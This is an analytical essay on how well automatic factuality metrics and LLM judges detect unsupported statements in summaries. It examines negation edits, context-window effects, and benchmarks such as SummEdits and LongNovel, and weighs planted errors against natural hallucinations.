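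### The trouble with negation

Rewriting summaries with negations meant to preserve their meaning sharply lowered their MiniCheck and UniEval scores on all three kinds of text. Mujahid and colleagues conclude that these metrics handle logically equivalent negations badly. That conclusion depends on the edits being equivalent, and many don't seem to be.

In the paper's example, GPT-4o correctly changed "computationally expensive" to "not a computationally inexpensive process". But the original also said certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, and the edited version says they do not, so a metric should give it a lower score.

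The team ran an NLI model to check whether the edited sentences contradicted the original summaries. The model flagged contradictions in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, depending on the dataset, and in at most about 5% of the sentences for any other type of edit. Mujahid and colleagues reply that when a negation is spread over several sentences, one of them can look contradictory even though the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. That may happen, but it doesn't explain the fluid-dynamics example.

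The NLI model flagged 56% of the negated sentences in the legal summaries. If it was right, and those sentences should score 0 while the others keep their average, MiniCheck's average should fall from 0.84 to 0.37 and UniEval's from 0.82 to 0.36. They actually fell to 0.40 and 0.39. Under these assumptions, both metrics behaved almost exactly as they should, and the problem is with AlignScore, whose average on the stories rose from 0.18 to 0.20 after negation.

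The NLI model may also misclassify double negatives, so the truth is probably somewhere in between. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024), whose method Mujahid and colleagues extended to long sources, found the same weakness in MiniCheck and UniEval on short ones. The rewrite in that paper's example does keep the original meaning. The original says that an author was mistaken about the day of a test, and the rewrite says that the author did not realise the test was not on that day. The weakness seems real, but the drop of 0.44 on legal text can't be used to measure it. Having a person read fifty of the negated sentences would resolve much of this uncertainty.

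### Edits that should change the score

Two of the seven edits, compression and adding a sentence from the source, can rightly change an average. If a ten-sentence summary has two unsupported sentences and compression removes one, the share of supported sentences rises from 80% to 89%. Legal summaries average 4.2 sentences, so adding one source sentence with a perfect score should raise AlignScore's mean from 0.52 to about 0.61. The mean rose to 0.58, which does not indicate a fault.

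MiniCheck's result is odder, because its score should have risen slightly but fell from 0.84 to 0.78. GPT-4o may have altered the sentence it inserted. The computer science answers also suggest that it did more than the prompt asked. They average 43 sentences, so one extra sentence could raise MiniCheck's mean by only about 0.015, yet it rose by 0.07. Very short answers in the set could explain part of the difference. No one checked the edits by hand, so it is hard to tell whether the metric or the edit is at fault.

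### More context and higher scores

Mujahid and colleagues used the original summaries and varied how many neighbouring sentences the embedding search includes on each side of a match, from none to two.

| Metric | Legal: 0 | Legal: 1 | Legal: 2 | Stories: 0 | Stories: 2 | Papers: 0 | Papers: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| MiniCheck | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
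| UniEval | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| SummaC, trained | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Mujahid and colleagues interpret the higher scores as an improvement, which is plausible for summaries that experts wrote. MiniCheck's results also suggest an improvement. Its average score for the stories is 0.19 with two neighbours and 0.56 with the whole document, so the snippets probably left out evidence.

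A higher average score for good summaries doesn't show that a metric is more accurate, because it may now score bad summaries higher too. Zhang and colleagues found that entailment scores for unfaithful sentences rose as the premise got longer. Suppose AlignScore's average for faithful legal summaries goes from 0.36 to 0.64, while the average for copies with a planted error goes from 0.20 to 0.60. The gap between the two has shrunk from 0.16 to 0.04, so the metric is probably worse at telling them apart.

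Planted errors are most useful here. Scoring the same faulty copies at every window size would show whether the gap between their scores and the originals' grows or shrinks. Scoring each summary against a judgment it doesn't summarize takes even less work. If those scores also rise, at least part of the increase comes from the metric becoming more lenient.

### Summary sentences that resemble the whole source

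Mujahid and colleagues also asked whether some sentences are harder to check because their evidence is dispersed. For each summary sentence *s* they computed its average similarity to all *n* sentences of the source:

Sim(s, D) = (1/n) · Σᵢ cos(e(s), e(dᵢ))

Here e(s) and e(dᵢ) are the embeddings of the summary sentence and the ith source sentence, and the cosine is close to 1 when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. They then grouped summary sentences by this value and averaged each metric's scores within each group.

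Three invented sentences, each compared with a source of five sentences, show what the measure captures.

| Summary sentence | Similarity to each source sentence | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A specific detail, stated once | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.26 |
| A general statement about the whole text | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |
| A specific detail, stated twice | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.50 |

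Scores fell as similarity rose, more clearly on the legal judgments than on the stories. General statements about a judgment or a plot condense many passages, so a metric that compares them with a few snippets will often miss part of the support.

On the computer-science papers, the trend reversed for many metrics, most clearly for UniEval and MiniCheck. Mujahid and colleagues suggest that several papers state the same thing, so a high average similarity can result from repetition rather than dispersion. The last two rows of the table have the same average, but the repeated detail is much easier to verify. Recording the highest similarity as well as the average would distinguish these two rows and test the explanation without new labels.

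### Harmless edits against real corrections

A better design uses both kinds of change on the same summary. Ramprasad and Wallace took summaries that people had marked as inconsistent and then corrected with as few changes as possible. A good metric should give the corrected version a higher score, and the score should barely change when the summary is paraphrased.

The trained version of SummaC did not give corrected summaries higher scores than the originals. Most of the other metrics did, but adding a random source sentence to an uncorrected summary also raised their scores, often by as much as a real correction did. Only GPT-4o-mini, prompted as a judge, consistently distinguished between the two kinds of change.

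The study also found that empty phrases can raise a score. Adding the fragment "The document discusses" to the end of a summary typically raised scores from metrics such as AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as a correction did. In one hand-picked example, MiniCheck's score for a false claim that water has a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. Averaging the claim's score with a score near 1 for the phrase would explain that rise, but not another example, in which a similar phrase raised AlignScore from 0.33 to 0.76. The mean of 0.33 and a perfect 1 is only 0.67, so the phrase must have changed the claim's score too.

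Changing the source tests whether a judge relies on its own knowledge instead of the text. Ramprasad and Wallace used Wikipedia texts that other researchers had altered to support a false statement. A judge that follows the source should prefer the false statement, which the altered text supports, over the true one. GPT-4o-mini preferred the unsupported statement in 3.1% of these cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. This failure is rare on well-known facts, but it could matter for fiction or for a report that revises an earlier figure.

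### SummEdits

Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, present SummEdits, a benchmark that combines harmless edits and planted errors and has people check each one. It takes three steps:

1. An annotator reads a source and a summary, and discards the summary if it has any error or is badly written. Only 58% of the summaries passed.
2. A language model, GPT-3.5, writes many slightly edited versions, some of which change the meaning.
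3. The same annotator labels each version as consistent, inconsistent or borderline. The benchmark leaves out the borderline ones, about 6%.

In SummEdits, the annotator reads the source only once and then judges small changes, which is fast. The benchmark has 6,348 examples from ten kinds of text, including meetings, US bills and podcasts. It cost about $3,000 in total and took roughly 15 hours of work for each kind. Agreement between annotators was high, with a kappa of 0.82 before borderline cases were removed and 0.92 after. SummEdits still needs human labels, but a team could copy the procedure on its own documents within a week.

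Of the edited summaries, 37% are still consistent, and a metric that gave every summary the same label would get a balanced accuracy of 50%. GPT-4 scored 82.4%, GPT-3.5 71.3%, QAFactEval 65.7% and the trained version of SummaC 58.8%, compared with an estimated 90.9% for people. GPT-4 reached 88.9% when it also saw the unedited summary, which closes about three quarters of its gap to people, so much of that gap came from not knowing which detail had changed.

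A test is too easy when one summary contains several errors. Average accuracy across the models rose from 59.2% for summaries with one type of error to 74.1% for those with four. In *SummExecEdit*, Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024) therefore had a model pick one stretch of the summary and write a replacement. They also removed edits that simply changed a date or number or swapped opposites. On the resulting benchmark, no model exceeded 74%, and AlignScore (57%) and MiniCheck (60%) were not far above chance.

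The researchers skipped a safeguard by counting every edit that passed an automatic filter as an error in the full benchmark. In a trial they labelled by hand, 6% to 8% of the suitably small edits made by the two models they later used caused no inconsistency, although the prompt had asked for one. A perfect checker could therefore lose three or four points of balanced accuracy.

### LongNovel

SummEdits has fairly short sources, such as paper abstracts and Shakespeare scenes of about 700 words. *LongNovel* (August 2026) uses planted errors with much longer ones. Its sources are consecutive chapters from Chinese novels and from BookSum, an English collection, at lengths of 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. The test set has 600 summaries, half of them labelled as hallucinated.

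In one of the two procedures that produce the errors, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite a human summary to include up to three of eight error types: a wrong entity, number, relationship, event, order of events or cause; a reversed statement; or an invented event. For example, one rewritten summary of *Sense and Sensibility* replaces Edward Ferrars with Robert Ferrars and has Fanny persuade her husband to be generous to his sisters, when in the novel she talks him out of it.

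The other procedure looks for errors that models made on their own. GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o write summaries, two language models rate the summaries for consistency, and a third makes the final decision. The paper's counts imply that 156 of the 300 hallucinated test summaries have planted errors and 144 have natural ones.

The table shows balanced accuracy in percent for judges that received the whole text.

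| Judge | 16k | 32k | 64k | 100k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on LongNovel | 77.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0 | 39.2 | 42.0 | 31.0 |

The paper concludes that detection gets worse as the text gets longer, which holds for several judges but not for DeepSeek-v4-flash, the best one. The differences are also uncertain because the two longest settings have only 100 summaries each. At 100,000 tokens, the 95% intervals are 75% to 90% for DeepSeek and 65% to 82% for GPT-5.2.

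MiniCheck most likely scored 31% because it returned no verdict on some inputs beyond its limit of about 32,000 tokens, and the benchmark counts a missing verdict as wrong. The score doesn't mean that it favours unfaithful summaries. At 100,000 tokens, it recognised none of the hallucinated summaries and only 62% of the faithful ones, whereas a checker that accepted everything would get all the faithful ones right.

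The position of the summary in the prompt also mattered. At 64,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% when the summary came after the novel and 40% when it came before. Putting the summary after the source is therefore a reasonable first choice when judging summaries of long texts.

Errors in causes and in the order of events were the hardest to find. GPT-5.2 identified 83% of wrong numbers but only 36% of events in the wrong order. The judge can find a wrong number by checking one passage, but it must compare distant chapters to find an error in order, because each statement can be true on its own. A test that inserts only wrong names and numbers would miss this weakness.

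### Are planted errors like real ones?

In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) classify hallucination benchmarks by whether their errors arise naturally, arise under deliberately arranged conditions, or are constructed. They argue that a score reflects both the detector and the benchmark. *LongNovel* combines natural and constructed errors in one score, so its main results don't show whether the judges detect both kinds equally well.

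The published counts do put a lower limit on how many summaries with natural errors each judge caught, and they show that these judges can do more than spot artificial edits. Over the four lengths, DeepSeek-v4-flash caught 243 of the 300 hallucinated summaries. Even if it caught all 156 with planted errors, it must have caught at least 87 of the 144 with natural ones, or 60%. For GPT-5.2, the minimum is 51%.

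But the natural errors are also a favourable sample, because language models decided which summaries contained them. If all those models missed an error, the summary could be labelled faithful. Two people checked 204 of the 600 test summaries and agreed well (0.90), but they compared a faithful and a hallucinated version side by side, which makes differences easier to see. The summarisers are also older than the models of late 2026.

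Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the natural examples alone raised its accuracy at 16,000 tokens from 56.8% to 57.7%. Adding human summaries and planted errors to the training data raised it to 77.3%. The same procedure produced planted errors for the test set, so the model may have learned to recognise errors made by that procedure. Separate results for natural and planted errors would show how much of the gain carries over to natural errors.

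Older results give good reason for caution about choosing a metric by how well it detects planted errors, because the ranking can reverse on real summaries. Laban and colleagues tested two entailment metrics, SummaC and DAE, on 150 examples from FactCC, a benchmark whose errors came from simple rules such as swapping a name or date. SummaC scored 96.8% and DAE scored 67.2%. On real summaries from AggreFact, DAE led with 76.0% and SummaC fell to 71.6%.

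Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests how well models locate errors in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, while GPT-5.4 had 0.45 and 0.07. The paper's explanation is that a planted error is a local change to clean text, while real errors are tied to the way the model wrote the caption. The paper still describes planted errors as useful for ranking models, and Gemini 3 Pro did score higher than GPT-5.4 on both kinds.

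*HalluPeer* (2026) reports more encouraging results. A detector trained only on errors planted in peer reviews found all 20 real errors in a set of 1,161 reviews, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. At that rate, it would raise about 250 false alarms, and only about one flag in fourteen would be correct. Changing the model that planted the errors hardly affected the results of the paper's detectors, so they had not just learned one model's style.

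Some errors by current models do look like planted ones. One GPT summary in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* says that Claude had the smallest gap to human references, followed by GPT, but the paper being summarised ranks GPT first. Swapping two names in a correct summary would produce the same mistake. A team can collect a few dozen confirmed errors from its own summariser and plant the same kinds, one at a time, in summaries it has already checked. If a metric doesn't give the altered summaries lower scores, there is little reason to pay for labels to test it further.
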